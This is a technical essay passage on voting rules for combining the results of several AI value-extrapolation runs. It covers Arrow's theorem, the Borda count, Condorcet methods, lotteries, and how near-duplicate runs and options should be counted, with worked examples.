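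Arrow's condition concerns what happens when the rankings change but the list of options doesn't. He illustrated it with a candidate who dies after the vote, but that example seems to fit a different condition, in which options are removed and the rankings stay fixed. Plurality violates both conditions. If B became impossible, E3's 24 runs would count for C, which would again lead A by 59 to 40.

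John Nash's theory of bargaining has a different condition, also called independence of irrelevant alternatives, which concerns changes to the list of options. If the parties would agree on an outcome, they should still agree on it after some other outcomes become unavailable, provided the disagreement point stays the same. Nash's rule satisfies this condition but violates Arrow's. It compares two options by how much each party prefers them to the disagreement point, so the comparison depends on a third outcome.

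### Incomplete and cyclic results

An AI could also give up a complete ranking and rank one option above another only when every endpoint agrees. In the four-endpoint example, it would then not rank any pair of options. Even B and D would remain unranked, because the single run at E4 disagrees with the other 99.

A milder change is to require transitivity only of strict preferences, so that A may tie with B and B with C even though A beats C. Allan Gibbard showed that every rule that meets this weaker requirement and Arrow's other conditions is an oligarchy. Some group of endpoints prevails whenever its members agree, and each member can prevent the combined ranking from reversing any of its strict preferences. A large oligarchy leaves most disputes as ties, while a small one gives the other endpoints little influence.

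The AI must still choose what to do when options are unranked. Under coherent extrapolated volition, it mostly refrains from acting where people disagree, but inaction also has consequences, and some endpoints may rank inaction last.

Accepting cycles leaves a similar problem. In the altered example, the AI could rule out D, which loses to A, B and C, and treat those three as tied. If it then chose among them by successive votes, the order of the votes would determine the winner. C would win if the first vote were A against B, A would win if it were B against C, and B would win if it were C against A.

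### Choosing by lottery

A lottery can treat the three rotating rankings equally by giving each option a one-third chance. More generally, a lottery can draw an endpoint with probability equal to its weight and follow that endpoint's ranking. The chance that A ends up above B is then the total weight of the endpoints that rank it there, so other options don't affect it. No endpoint is a dictator before the draw, but the one drawn becomes a dictator. In the original four-endpoint example, this method gives A a 40% chance, C 35%, B 24% and D 1%. B gets less than a quarter even though it beats every other option, and D gets a chance even though 99 runs rank it below B.

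Another method looks for a lottery that no option beats more than half the time. It chooses B for certain in the original example, but in the altered example it gives A about 29%, B 20% and C 51%. Nash learning from human feedback, a way of training language models, looks for this kind of lottery. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that Nash learning works directly from comparisons between pairs of answers, without first reducing them to one score per answer.

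Lotteries make more sense when endpoints are treated as parties. A party that loses a fair draw at least had a chance, although that may be little comfort if there is only one future to choose. If endpoints are treated as evidence and one option is more likely to be right, drawing lots only adds a risk of choosing wrongly.

### Strengths of preference without a common scale

The remaining way to avoid the theorem is to use strengths of preference as well as rankings. Arrow excluded them because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that including them doesn't avoid the theorem if each endpoint has its own separate scale.

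Under independence, a comparison of A and B can depend only on the numbers for A and B. For E1 these are 10 and 3, but rescaling can turn them into 1 and 0, or 1,000,000 and 0, without changing E1's preferences. We can therefore learn from the two numbers only that E1 prefers A, which we already knew from its ranking, so Arrow's theorem still applies.

Adding the numbers anyway gives an arbitrary result. Without E4, the weighted totals are 5.66 for C, 4.65 for B and 4.24 for A. E1's numbers would describe the same endpoint if we doubled them, but A would then come first with 8.24.

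What makes a difference is being able to compare endpoints with one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several kinds of comparison are enough to satisfy Arrow's conditions, once these are restated for numbers:

- If we can compare gains and losses between endpoints, the AI can add them up.
- If we can compare how well different endpoints do, it can choose the option under which the worst-off endpoint does best.
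- If all endpoints share a zero that separates acceptable futures from unacceptable ones, it can minimize the number of endpoints that find the outcome unacceptable, with a fixed way of breaking ties.

Longer reflection may make each endpoint's numbers more precise without making any of these comparisons possible. MacAskill and colleagues show how an apparently natural comparison can fail. Utilitarianism values each year of life equally, while prioritarianism gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Both hold that saving two people in identical situations is twice as good as saving one, so we might try to set the value of saving one life equal in both theories. Suppose saving someone gives them nine more years, and the prioritarian values a life by the square root of its length. This method then gives no single exchange rate, because one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian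 units for a person aged 16 but about 17 for a person aged 64.

Grades have the same difficulty. Ranking futures by the median of the endpoints' grades (good, acceptable or terrible) would satisfy Arrow's conditions, restated for grades, but only if "terrible" meant the same for E1 as for E2. If each endpoint can draw its own lines between grades, a close relative of Arrow's theorem applies.

If no fact determines how the endpoints' scales compare, the designer has to choose a comparison. One form of normalization rescales every endpoint's scores so that the gap between its best and worst options is the same for all endpoints. This makes the scores comparable by stipulation, but it violates independence, because the ranking of A and B now depends on which options are best and worst.

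### What the theorem means for AI alignment

Most applications of Arrow's theorem to AI concern training on human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and developers combine the judgments to guide its behaviour. In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) concludes from Arrow's theorem and a related theorem of Sen's that this method can't align an AI with everyone. *Learning How to Vote with Principles* (2024) includes the claim that one can use Arrow's theorem to prove that no AI system treats all its users and supervisors equally. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) goes further, stating that no coherent definition of society's best interest is fair, consistent and non-dictatorial.

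These conclusions are too strong. Plurality and the Borda count treat all voters equally and always return a complete ranking, which may include ties. They fail Arrow's conditions because they violate independence, so the theorem rules out a fair method only if fairness includes independence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, surprisingly little has been written to justify that condition. Mishra is right that different voting rules can produce differently aligned models, and his proposal that developers disclose their rules is sensible even without an impossibility theorem.

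Sen's theorem concerns personal rights. In his example, two people, Lewd and Prude, each have the right to decide whether to read a controversial novel. Lewd would rather read it than have nobody read it, and Prude would rather nobody read it than read it himself. Both would rather Prude read it than Lewd read it. Respecting both rights and this shared preference produces a cycle. Mishra infers that democratic training can protect the private preferences of at most one person. But the cycle arises only because Lewd and Prude care about each other's reading. An AI can often avoid such conflicts by giving different users different answers.

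Other researchers use the theorem to ask which of its conditions to relax. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), by Vincent Conitzer and colleagues, notes the large literature on weakening these conditions. It adds that a similar theorem applies to rules that only pick a winner, so an AI can't avoid the problem just by not ranking the other options. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) suggests that AI systems may not face the incomparable preferences behind Arrow's result. That would help only if an AI could compare the strength of different people's preferences, since Sen showed that measuring each person's preferences more precisely isn't enough.

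Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, question the Pareto condition instead. They let a moral theory's weight vary between actions, because its predictions may be reliable for one action and poor for another. Suppose one theory scores actions A and B at 10 and 9, and another scores them at 2 and 1, so both rank A higher. If the first theory has a weight of 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B, and the second theory has the remaining weight, the weighted totals are 2.8 for A and 8.2 for B, so B wins even though both theories rank it lower. The same could happen in extrapolation if a designer trusted a run more for some options than for others.

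Standard training on human feedback already violates independence. Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited comparisons and a separate score for each answer, the usual method ranks answers as the Borda count would. If developers first replace each divided judgment with the majority's choice, it ranks them by how many majority contests they win. In the altered example, A, B and C would tie with two wins each. When majority preferences form a cycle, no ranking can agree with all of them, though *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) treats it as obvious that a final ranking should agree with majority preferences.

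Arrow's theorem also doesn't show how often problems such as cycles will occur. If every possible set of rankings were equally likely, cycles would become more common as the numbers of voters and options grew. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even small systematic departures from that assumption can make cycles much rarer. Runs of one extrapolation procedure are unlikely to produce every ranking equally often, so a designer could use trial runs to see how common cycles are before deciding how to resolve them.

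## Choosing a rule when endpoints only rank the options

An endpoint may rank the options without measuring how far apart they are. MacAskill and colleagues give Kant's ethics as a plausible example. For Kant, murder is worse than lying and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but it seems to make no sense to ask which gap is larger. An extrapolation run could end at such a view, or a designer who distrusts the numbers that runs produce could keep only the rankings. Arrow's theorem implies that every rule for combining rankings has some fault, but the faults differ, and in the four-endpoint example different rules select different futures.

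### Several counts of the same rankings

Plurality counts only first choices, so it elects A, the human future, which 40 runs rank first, even though 36 runs rank it last. Writers on moral uncertainty call the corresponding rule My Favourite Option, which chooses the option most likely to be best.

A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. In the example it is B, the shared future. A Condorcet method is any rule that elects the Condorcet winner when there is one. These methods differ in how they handle cycles. The Simpson-Kramer method finds each option's largest defeat, measured by margin, and elects the option whose largest defeat is smallest. Here it elects B, which has no defeats, while the largest defeats of A, C and D are 20, 28 and 98.

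If the AI used those figures to rank all four options, it would put A above C, even though C beats A by 60 to 40. *Condorcet versus participation criterion in social welfare rules* (Can, Ergin and Pourpouneh, 2017) proves that the method's full ranking can contradict the majority ranking, even though the method always elects a Condorcet winner.

The Borda count uses every position in every ranking. MacAskill and colleagues score an option by the number of options an endpoint ranks below it minus the number ranked above it, multiplied by the endpoint's weight. Without ties, this orders the options exactly as the simpler version does, which gives one point for each option ranked below. With four options, first place earns 3 points, second place 1, third place −1 and last place −3. For 100 runs the scores are:

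| Option | E1 (40 runs) | E2 (35) | E3 (24) | E4 (1) | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | −105 | −24 | −3 | −12 |
| B | 40 | 35 | 72 | −1 | 146 |
| C | −120 | 105 | 24 | 1 | 10 |
| D | −40 | −35 | −72 | 3 | −144 |

An option's Borda score is also the sum of its margins in the head-to-head votes. B's margins are 20, 28 and 98, which add up to 146.

One common rule, instant runoff, even elects C. It repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first choices and passes that option's runs to their next choice, until one option has a majority. D is removed first and B second, both transfers go to C, and C beats A by 60 to 40. MacAskill and colleagues reject this rule because ranking an option higher can make it lose.

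Chance also affects some of these results more than others. If the shares in the example were the true long-run shares and the runs were independent, C would overtake A on first choices in about a quarter of new sets of 100 runs. B would still be the Condorcet winner in about 97% of them.

### What first choices leave out

MacAskill and colleagues argue against plurality with a case they call Judge. Julia must pass a verdict on Smith, who is accused of murder and who she is confident is innocent. A crowd outside will riot and kill several people if she acquits him. She can convict him, call for a retrial or acquit him, and she has some credence in three moral theories:

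- Utilitarianism (35%): convict, retrial, acquit
- Common-sense morality (34%): retrial, acquit, convict
- A deontological theory (31%): acquit, retrial, convict

Under plurality, Julia should convict. But a retrial is almost as likely to be the best option, and she is certain that it is at least second best, while she has 65% credence that conviction is the worst. A retrial is the Condorcet winner, beating conviction by 65 to 35 and acquittal by 69 to 31. It also has the highest Borda score, with 68 points against −8 for acquittal and −60 for conviction.

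Some of the case's appeal may come from information that rankings leave out. Readers know that a deontologist considers convicting an innocent man a grave wrong, not merely the third of three options. Still, it is hard to see why a voting rule should ignore everything below first place, as plurality does.

Their second case, Hiring Decision, has no Condorcet winner. Jason, a manager, is choosing between a single mother with no other job prospects, a well-qualified graduate from a privileged background, and a young black man from a poor background who has other offers. Jason has credences of 30%, 30% and 40% in the three rotating rankings from the discussion of cycles. The mother beats the graduate by 70 to 30, the graduate beats the young man by 60 to 40, and the young man beats the mother by 70 to 30. Each candidate loses once, the young man by 20 points and the others by 40, so the Simpson-Kramer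 method selects the young man. The Borda count does too, with scores of 20 for him, 0 for the mother and −20 for the graduate.

Invented cases may be unrepresentative, as MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* (2023) tested voting rules using the answers of 51,122 people, who each responded to 13 dilemmas about a self-driving car with failing brakes. The answers determined how to divide 100 votes among six moral principles. The Borda count appeared to work well on average, judged by how many principles its decisions respected or violated, but the results depended heavily on how the researchers formulated the principles. Each dilemma also had only two choices, so the Borda count differed from majority voting only when a principle did not clearly favor either choice and contributed no points. The experiment therefore reveals little about longer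 lists of options, where the rules can disagree much more.

### When more support makes the result worse

MacAskill and colleagues argue for the Borda count mainly from a general condition they call Updating Consistency. Suppose a theory and the combined ranking both place one option above another. If someone's credence in that theory rises and their other credences shrink in proportion, the combined ranking should still place the first option above the second.

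Their case Tactical Decisions shows how the Simpson-Kramer method violates this condition. Jane, a military commander, must take aid to a distant town through enemy territory. She can bomb a hospital to distract the enemy, bomb an ammunition factory, go in with light arms, or go in with heavy arms that will kill every enemy soldier. She has credence in five theories, then hears arguments that raise her credence in the fifth.

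| Theory | Credence before | Credence after | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 5/16 | 5/20 | hospital, factory, light, heavy |
| Partial consequentialism | 3/16 | 3/20 | heavy, hospital, factory, light |
| Mild non-consequentialism | 3/16 | 3/20 | heavy, hospital, light, factory |
| Moderate non-consequentialism | 4/16 | 4/20 | factory, light, heavy, hospital |
| Thoroughgoing non-consequentialism | 1/16 | 5/20 | light, heavy, factory, hospital |

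The next table gives each option's largest defeat and its Borda score, in sixteenths before the change and in twentieths after it.

| Option | Largest defeat before | Largest defeat after | Borda before | Borda after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 6 | 10 | 6 | −6 |
| Factory | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Light arms | 8 | 4 | −10 | 2 |
| Heavy arms | 4 | 8 | 0 | 4 |

The Simpson-Kramer method selects heavy arms before the change in credence and the factory after it. The only theory to gain credence ranks heavy arms above the factory, so the new arguments for that theory have led to a result it ranks lower. Two more elaborate Condorcet methods, Schulze's method and ranked pairs, make the same switch. The Borda count switches from the hospital, which the fifth theory ranks last, to heavy arms, which that theory ranks second.

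No Condorcet method can avoid this problem in general. Moulin (1988), in *Condorcet's principle implies the no show paradox*, proved that with at least four options and 25 voters, every such method sometimes gives a voter a better result for not voting than for voting sincerely. Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016), in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, showed that 12 voters are enough and found a Condorcet method that avoids the paradox for four options and up to 11 voters.

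With three options, the Simpson-Kramer method avoids the paradox if it breaks ties in a fixed order. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (2024) proves that, among Condorcet methods that depend only on each ranking's share of the vote, only refinements of Simpson-Kramer avoid it. The objection to Condorcet methods therefore applies to choices among four or more options.

### Adding runs to an extrapolation

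In an extrapolation, weights change whenever the AI carries out more runs. We can read Tactical Decisions as sixteen runs followed by four more that all end at the fifth ranking. Under the Simpson-Kramer method, adding those four runs changes the winner from heavy arms to the factory, even though heavy arms ranks above the factory in all four. If the four runs stand for four people, those people could reasonably complain, because they would have done better if the AI had left them out.

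The violation is less clearly a fault if endpoints are evidence. MacAskill and colleagues defend Updating Consistency by saying that all that should matter about an option is how highly each theory ranks it and how much credence each theory has. But a run's whole ranking may be evidence about the whole correct ranking, and the Kemeny rule treats it that way. Can and colleagues prove that adding a voter never increases the number of pairs on which the Kemeny ranking disagrees with that voter's ranking. The new top option can still be one that the voter ranks lower than the old one. Adding a run could therefore bring an AI's estimate of the whole ranking closer to that run's ranking while changing the AI's first choice to an option the run ranks lower.

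The problem also arises only when there is a cycle before or after the new runs are added. Suppose X is the Condorcet winner, and the AI adds runs that all rank X above Y. X still beats Y afterwards, so Y can't be the new Condorcet winner. In the four-endpoint example, extra runs at E1 leave B in first place until E1 has more than half of all runs, at which point A wins. A designer whose trial runs rarely produce cycles has little reason to worry about violations of Updating Consistency.

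Condorcet methods have a related fault when runs come in batches. Suppose the AI carries out 100 runs on each of two days, with three options:

- Day one: 40 runs rank the options A, B, C; 30 rank them B, C, A; and 30 rank them C, A, B.
- Day two: 55 runs rank them A, C, B, and 45 rank them C, B, A.

On day one the options form a cycle, and A wins under the Simpson-Kramer method because its largest defeat is by 20, while the others' are by 40. On day two A beats both rivals by 55 to 45. But in the combined 200 runs, C beats A by 105 to 95 and B by 130 to 70, so every Condorcet method elects C. Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick proved that all Condorcet methods can produce such reversals. According to *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*, when there are three options, a version of the Simpson-Kramer method avoids them for up to seven voters, but no Condorcet method does so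 for larger numbers in general. Under the Borda count, an option that wins both batches always wins the combined count, because its combined score is the sum of its two scores.

### Whether the Borda count invents strengths of preference

Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, objects that the Borda count makes sense only if rankings represent underlying numerical values. In the simpler version, the option third from last earns twice as many points as the one second from last, and nothing in a ranking justifies that ratio. Tarsney allows that for human voters, equal steps may be a reasonable guess at strengths of preference that we would like to add up but can't observe, but a theory that really is ordinal has no such strengths. He adds that MacAskill's way of handling ties openly treats theories as numerical, because it rescales each theory's scores to give them equal variance,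 and a ranking has no variance.

The four-endpoint example shows how much the equal steps can matter. If we put E1's own numbers on a scale from 3 for its best option to −3 for its worst, B gets −1.2, but the Borda count gives it 1 because it comes second. The same is true of E2, so for 75 of the 100 runs the count scores B higher than the endpoints' own scales do. This is a reason to keep the numbers when they are available.

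MacAskill (2014) agrees that we shouldn't force numbers onto ordinal theories, arguing in *Normative Uncertainty* that doing so fails to take one's credence in those theories seriously enough. He and his colleagues argue for the Borda count using conditions that involve only rankings and credences. One condition is Updating Consistency. Among the commonly discussed rules, only scoring rules, which award points for each position in a ranking, satisfy it. Plurality is a scoring rule, so to exclude it they also require that a higher position always earn more points than a lower one. The last condition, Cancellation, requires all options to tie if, for every pair, the credence in theories that prefer the first option equals the credence in theories that prefer the second. Young proved in 1974 that the Borda count is the only scoring rule that satisfies Cancellation.

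This is a good reply to the objection that anyone who uses the Borda count must believe in hidden strengths of preference. The scores can be calculated entirely from head-to-head margins, which depend only on how much weight is on each side. But the defence of Cancellation raises the problem of strength again. Suppose half the weight ranks three options A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Cancellation requires a three-way tie, although B might seem a better compromise because it is last in neither ranking. MacAskill and colleagues reply that favouring B would be the ordinal equivalent of risk aversion, and that we should be neutral about risk here if we are neutral about it when theories supply numbers. But risk neutrality lets a gain cancel a loss of equal size, and a ranking doesn't show whether the step from second place to first is the same size as the step from second to last,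 so the reply assumes the equal steps that Tarsney questions.

In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, Maskin (2024) criticizes Arrow's condition for preventing voting rules from responding to strength of preference. He derives the Borda count using a weaker condition that lets the comparison of two options depend on how many others a voter ranks between them. This supports the Borda count for endpoints that have strengths of preference the AI failed to record, but not for endpoints that have none.

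Tarsney prefers to combine theories in stages. In his example, Dorothy can save five people only by shooting at a runaway truck to destroy it, which would kill its innocent driver and destroy the priceless art inside. She has 30% credence in each of two theories that supply comparable numbers. One favours shooting, and the other, which gives great weight to art, opposes it. Her remaining credence is in two theories that supply no numbers, with 25% in one that favours shooting and 15% in one that opposes it. A direct vote favours shooting by 55 to 45. But if Dorothy first adds up the numbers from the first two theories, the total is against shooting, because the theory that gives great weight to art assigns a larger difference in value between the options. In the second stage, all 60% of her credence in those two theories counts against shooting, which loses by 75 to 25.

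Tarsney, in *Vive la Différence?*, defends this approach only tentatively, as the least bad of three. If some extrapolation runs end with comparable numbers and others only with rankings, a designer would face the same choice of whether to combine the numerical endpoints first, and that choice could reverse the result.

### When the Borda count passes over a majority's favourite

The Borda count can also fail to elect a Condorcet winner. Suppose six of E2's runs and five of E3's had ended at E1 instead. E1 would then have 51 runs, so A would be first for a majority and beat every other option head to head. The Borda count would still elect B, by 136 points to 44. If the other endpoints kept their original proportions to one another, E1 would need about two thirds of the runs for the Borda count to elect A.

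MacAskill and colleagues reply with an analogy to a tennis tournament. One player beats everyone, but always in a final-set tiebreak. Another loses to that player by two points and beats everyone else in straight sets. A Condorcet method would choose the first player and the Borda count the second, and they find it unclear who deserves to win. The analogy weakens the assumption that a good rule must elect the Condorcet winner, but it gives no reason to prefer the Borda count's choice. Whether there is such a reason depends on what we can infer about B from its large wins over weak options.

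### What each rule offers on the two readings

If endpoints are evidence, each rule suits a different pattern of errors. The Borda count suits runs that order every option except the best at random. B's 99–1 win over D would then be strong evidence for B, because if A were best, runs would order B and D at random and would almost never produce such a lopsided result. But D, the long shot, may be worse than B whether or not A is better than both. The 98 points that B gets from this comparison in the original example, out of its total of 146, may therefore be poor evidence that B is better than A. The Kemeny rule fits better if each run has the same chance of being right about any pair of options, good or bad. Plurality may make sense if runs examine their favourite carefully and rank the rest carelessly. Test questions with known answers could help show which pattern holds, if runs rank several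 answers to each.

If endpoints are parties, plurality is hard to defend in the original example because it gives 40 runs their favourite future and 36 their least favourite. A Condorcet winner has the advantage that no majority prefers any other single option to it. When a cycle leaves no Condorcet winner, any choice disappoints some majority, and the Simpson-Kramer method keeps the largest such majority as small as possible. The Borda count better protects a minority that ranks the majority's favourite last, but whoever draws up the list of options could change the scores by adding near-copies of an option. If agents with their own aims report the rankings, they may also vote strategically.

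When all the runs start from one person, the choice of rule seems to be more about rationality than fairness. In *Impartial Ordinalism*, Nehring (2023) describes a decision-maker who is unsure which ranking they will come to hold and knows nothing about strengths of preference. He suggests that the same analysis can apply to many voters if we imagine choosing for them without knowing which of them we will be. In the example where E1 has 51 runs, someone choosing this way would have a 51% chance of getting their first choice from A and a 30% chance of their last. B would give them a 19% chance of their first choice, an 80% chance of their second and a 1% chance of their third. B is better if second place is nearly as good as first, and A may be better if second place is nearly as bad as last.

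## Counting near-duplicate endpoints and options

The voting rules so far start from a list of weighted endpoints and a list of options. Somebody has to draw up both lists and decide when two similar entries count as one. A rule can handle copies well on one list and badly on the other. The Borda count gives the same result if a designer splits an endpoint into two identical ones with half the weight each, but in the four-endpoint example, adding two near-copies of C to the list of options changes the winner.

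### Splitting an endpoint

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) describes someone with 10% credence in egoism and 90% in utilitarianism, split equally among ten versions of utilitarianism. Each version gets 9%, so My Favourite Theory, the rule of following the single most credible theory, recommends egoism, even when that means doing something the person is 90% sure is wrong.

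The same thing can happen in the four-endpoint example. The rule of following the largest endpoint selects A, because E1 is the largest. Suppose E1's 40 runs turn out to form two groups of 20 that disagree only about a question irrelevant to the four options. E2, with 35 runs, is then the largest endpoint, and the rule selects C, which all 40 of E1's runs rank last.

Any rule that adds up weights is immune to this, because two groups of 20 runs still add 40 to A's first-choice total and 40 to its total over B. Plurality, the Borda count, methods based on head-to-head margins, a lottery that draws an endpoint by weight, and the weighted Nash bargaining solution are all immune.

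Defenders of My Favourite Theory have tried to specify when two theories count as one. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) repeats a principle he proposed with Olle Torpman, that you should treat two theories as one if and only if you are certain that you will never face a choice on which they differ. MacAskill and colleagues object with a case in which Tracy has 2% credence in utilitarianism and 98% in prioritarianism. She isn't sure how much extra weight prioritarianism should give to the worse-off, so she splits the 98% among 98 versions, at 1% each. These versions differ in a few rare cases, so they count as separate theories. Tracy must then follow utilitarianism, which has the highest credence of any single theory, even on a question where all 98 versions oppose it.

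Gustafsson replies that if the objection works because the 98 versions obviously belong together, there must be a non-arbitrary way to group theories, and My Favourite Theory can use it. (He rejects the rule anyway, because in some sequences of choices it leads to a plan that every theory ranks as worse in expectation than another available plan.) The reply is fair, but it doesn't supply the grouping. Under the principle as it stands, the rule couldn't choose between extrapolated endpoints. Two long runs of reflection will almost certainly differ about some possible choice, so a hundred runs would produce a hundred separate endpoints, all tied for largest.

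### Whether forty similar runs deserve forty votes

Adding up weights solves the splitting problem, but the weights themselves may be wrong. If E1's 40 runs are near-duplicates, perhaps they should not get 40 votes. The table shows each endpoint's weight, in percent, under five ways of counting.

| Way of counting | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per run | 40 | 35 | 24 | 1 |
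| One vote per distinct endpoint | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| One vote per cluster, comparing numbers | 33 | 20 | 14 | 33 |
| One vote per cluster, comparing rankings | 50 | 29 | 20 | 0.8 |
| Runs weighted by dissimilarity | 41 | 36 | 21 | 1.5 |

The two cluster rows differ because they use different measures of similarity. One measure counts the pairs of options that two endpoints rank in opposite orders. E2 differs from E3 on two of the six pairs, and from E4 on two. If a difference of two pairs is small enough to join endpoints, E2 links E3 and E4 into one cluster and E1 is left alone. The other measure is the distance between endpoints after each one's numbers are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. E2 is then about twice as far from E4 as from E3, and a cut-off between the two distances joins only E2 and E3. In both rows, the endpoints in a cluster share its vote in proportion to their runs.

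Weighting runs by dissimilarity avoids a cut-off. In the last row, each run's weight is 1 divided by its total similarity to all 100 runs, where similarity is the share of the six pairs that two runs put in the same order. This hardly changes the weights, because even very different endpoints agree on some pairs. If only identical rankings counted as similar, the same formula would give every endpoint 25%. The designer therefore still has to choose how quickly similarity falls as rankings diverge.

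The Borda count elects B in all five rows. In a lottery that draws an endpoint by weight, however, D's chance ranges from under 1% to 33%, even though every row uses the same runs. In the third row, the majorities form a cycle in which B beats D, D beats C, and C beats B.

All the methods here that discount similar runs judge similarity by where the runs ended, which seems to be a mistake. If endpoints are evidence, agreement between runs that reached E1 independently should count in its favour. A discount makes sense only when runs share a cause, such as a common model or prompt, that could make them err together. If endpoints are parties, forty people who agree should keep forty votes, because merging those votes into one would unfairly deny thirty-nine people a vote.

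Looking for duplicates among the starting points makes more sense. Suppose E1's 40 runs came from only four people, ten runs each, while the other 60 runs came from 60 different people. One vote per person would give E1 about 6% of the weight and E2 about 55%. C would then be the first choice of a majority and would also win the Borda count. Dissimilarity can still be useful if the designer wants to cover the range of possible outlooks evenly and has sampled some parts of it more heavily than others. But that aim differs from giving each person a say, and it still requires a measure of distance between outlooks.

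### Copies that hurt and copies that help

Copies of an option can hurt it under plurality. Suppose the list of futures includes A and a slight variant of it, and E1's runs divide equally over which is better. Each version then gets 20 first choices, and C wins with 35. *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (Tideman, 1987) generalized the idea that a voting rule should avoid such vote splitting. Options are clones if every voter ranks them with no other option in between. A rule is independent of clones if removing one clone never changes whether the winner comes from its group, or which option outside the group wins.

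Under the Borda count, adding near-copies of an option can help it win. If two near-copies of C are added to the four-endpoint example, and every endpoint ranks them just below C, then C beats each copy by 100 to 0 and its score rises from 10 to 210. B beats each copy by only 64 to 36, so its score rises from 146 to 202. C now wins, even though no run has changed its ranking of the original four futures.

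Adding near-copies can make other options win too. With two near-copies ranked just below it, A would win by 188 to 186. D would win with 146 near-copies, even though 99 of the 100 runs rank it below B.

### Rules that resist clones

Two Condorcet methods, ranked pairs and Schulze's method, are independent of clones. Ranked pairs accepts head-to-head majorities in order of size, starting with the largest, and skips any that would complete a cycle with those already accepted. It needs a particular tie-breaking rule to be fully independent of clones, according to *Complete independence of clones in the ranked pairs rule* (Zavist and Tideman 1989). Schulze's method compares chains of majorities. A chain from X to Y is as strong as its smallest margin, and X ranks above Y if the strongest chain from X to Y is stronger than the strongest chain from Y to X.

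When B is the Condorcet winner, as in the original example, ranked pairs and Schulze's method both elect it however many copies of C the list contains. Their advantage over simpler Condorcet methods appears when there is a cycle. In the altered example, where E2 ranks the options C, A, B, D, A beats B by 50 points, B beats C by 28, and C beats A by 20. Ranked pairs, Schulze's method and the Simpson-Kramer method all elect A. If A is replaced with three versions that the runs rank in rotation, with about a third of the runs supporting each order, each version loses to another by about 33 points. C's largest defeat is only 28 points, so the Simpson-Kramer method now elects C, while ranked pairs and Schulze's method still elect a version of A.

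However, both methods can respond badly to added runs, as in the case of Jane, the military commander. Scoring rules avoid that problem, but none is independent of clones unless it ignores the rankings. Instant runoff is independent of clones, but ranking an option higher can make it lose. So among the commonly discussed rules, a designer has to choose between protection from copied options and a consistent response to added runs.

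Real copies are also rarely perfect clones. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, measures how close two options are to being clones in two ways, by the share of voters who do not rank them next to each other and by the average number of options ranked between them. If one voter in ten ranks two near-copies far apart in a list of a hundred options, the first measure changes little but the second changes a great deal.

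Delemazure proves that no rule can extend full independence to near-clones if it follows the majority when only two options remain. Suppose 50 runs rank three options X, Y, Z, another 50 rank them Z, Y, X, and one ranks them X, Z, Y. Y and Z are perfect clones, and X and Y would be too without the last run.

- If X wins, removing it should make its near-clone Y win, but Z beats Y by 51 to 50.
- If Y wins, removing it should make Z win, but X beats Z by 51 to 50.
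- If Z wins, removing it should make Y win, but X beats Y by 51 to 50.

A weaker condition requires only that the designer can safely remove at least one of two near-clones. With four or more options, instant runoff, ranked pairs and Schulze's method all fail even this condition, however close the near-clones are. But every Condorcet method meets it whenever there is a Condorcet winner, because at least one of the near-clones must be a loser, and removing a loser leaves the Condorcet winner in place.

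Delemazure also examined Scottish local elections, figure skating results, and small groups' rankings of statements that a language model had written to summarize their opinions. None of the 1,070 Scottish elections contained perfect clones, although parties often ran several candidates. Across the three datasets, the closer two options were to being clones, the less often removing one changed the winner, especially under rules that are independent of perfect clones. These rules therefore give useful protection in practice, even though the theorems show what can go wrong. The language model's statements were often very similar, which suggests that an AI drafting its own list of futures would produce many near-copies without anyone intending it.

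### Measuring the size of an option

MacAskill and colleagues prefer to repair the Borda count. In an example they take from Graham Oddie, Sophie can do nothing while a runaway train kills five people, flip a switch so that it kills one person instead, or push a large man onto the track to stop it. Given her credences in three moral theories, flipping the switch wins with 50 points to 40 for doing nothing. If she can flip the switch either left or right, with the same consequences, doing nothing wins by 60 to 50.

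They solve this with a measure, which assigns each option a share of the space of possible options. An option's Borda score then depends on the total size of the options below and above it, rather than on their number. If each of Sophie's three options has a third of the space, the two ways of flipping the switch have a sixth each, and the split changes none of the scores. In the interview *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty*, MacAskill explains that drinking tea tomorrow takes up more of the space than drinking tea with your left hand at 3pm tomorrow.

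In the four-endpoint example, giving each original future a quarter of the space produces scores of 36.5 for B and 2.5 for C. Dividing C's quarter equally among C and its two near-copies leaves B at 36.5 and raises C to 19.2. C still gains because every run ranks it above its copies, but the group's quarter of the space limits the gain.

This works only if there is a reasonable way to decide how large the options are. Giving each of the four original futures a quarter of the space assumes that the original list was correct, although the designer chose that list. Someone could argue that there are far more ways to design happy digital minds than to preserve human life as it is, and so give the three versions of C a combined half of the space and each other future a sixth. C would then win by 35.0 to 33.7. Counting physical variations seems a poor guide to moral importance, but it is hard to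 say what should replace it.

Nehring (2018), in *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, derives the weights from the rankings themselves, so no outside measure is needed. A simple version would weight each head-to-head margin by the rival's share of first choices. No one ranks either near-copy of C first, so the copies would have no effect. The drawback is that the importance of a comparison then depends on how popular the rival is.

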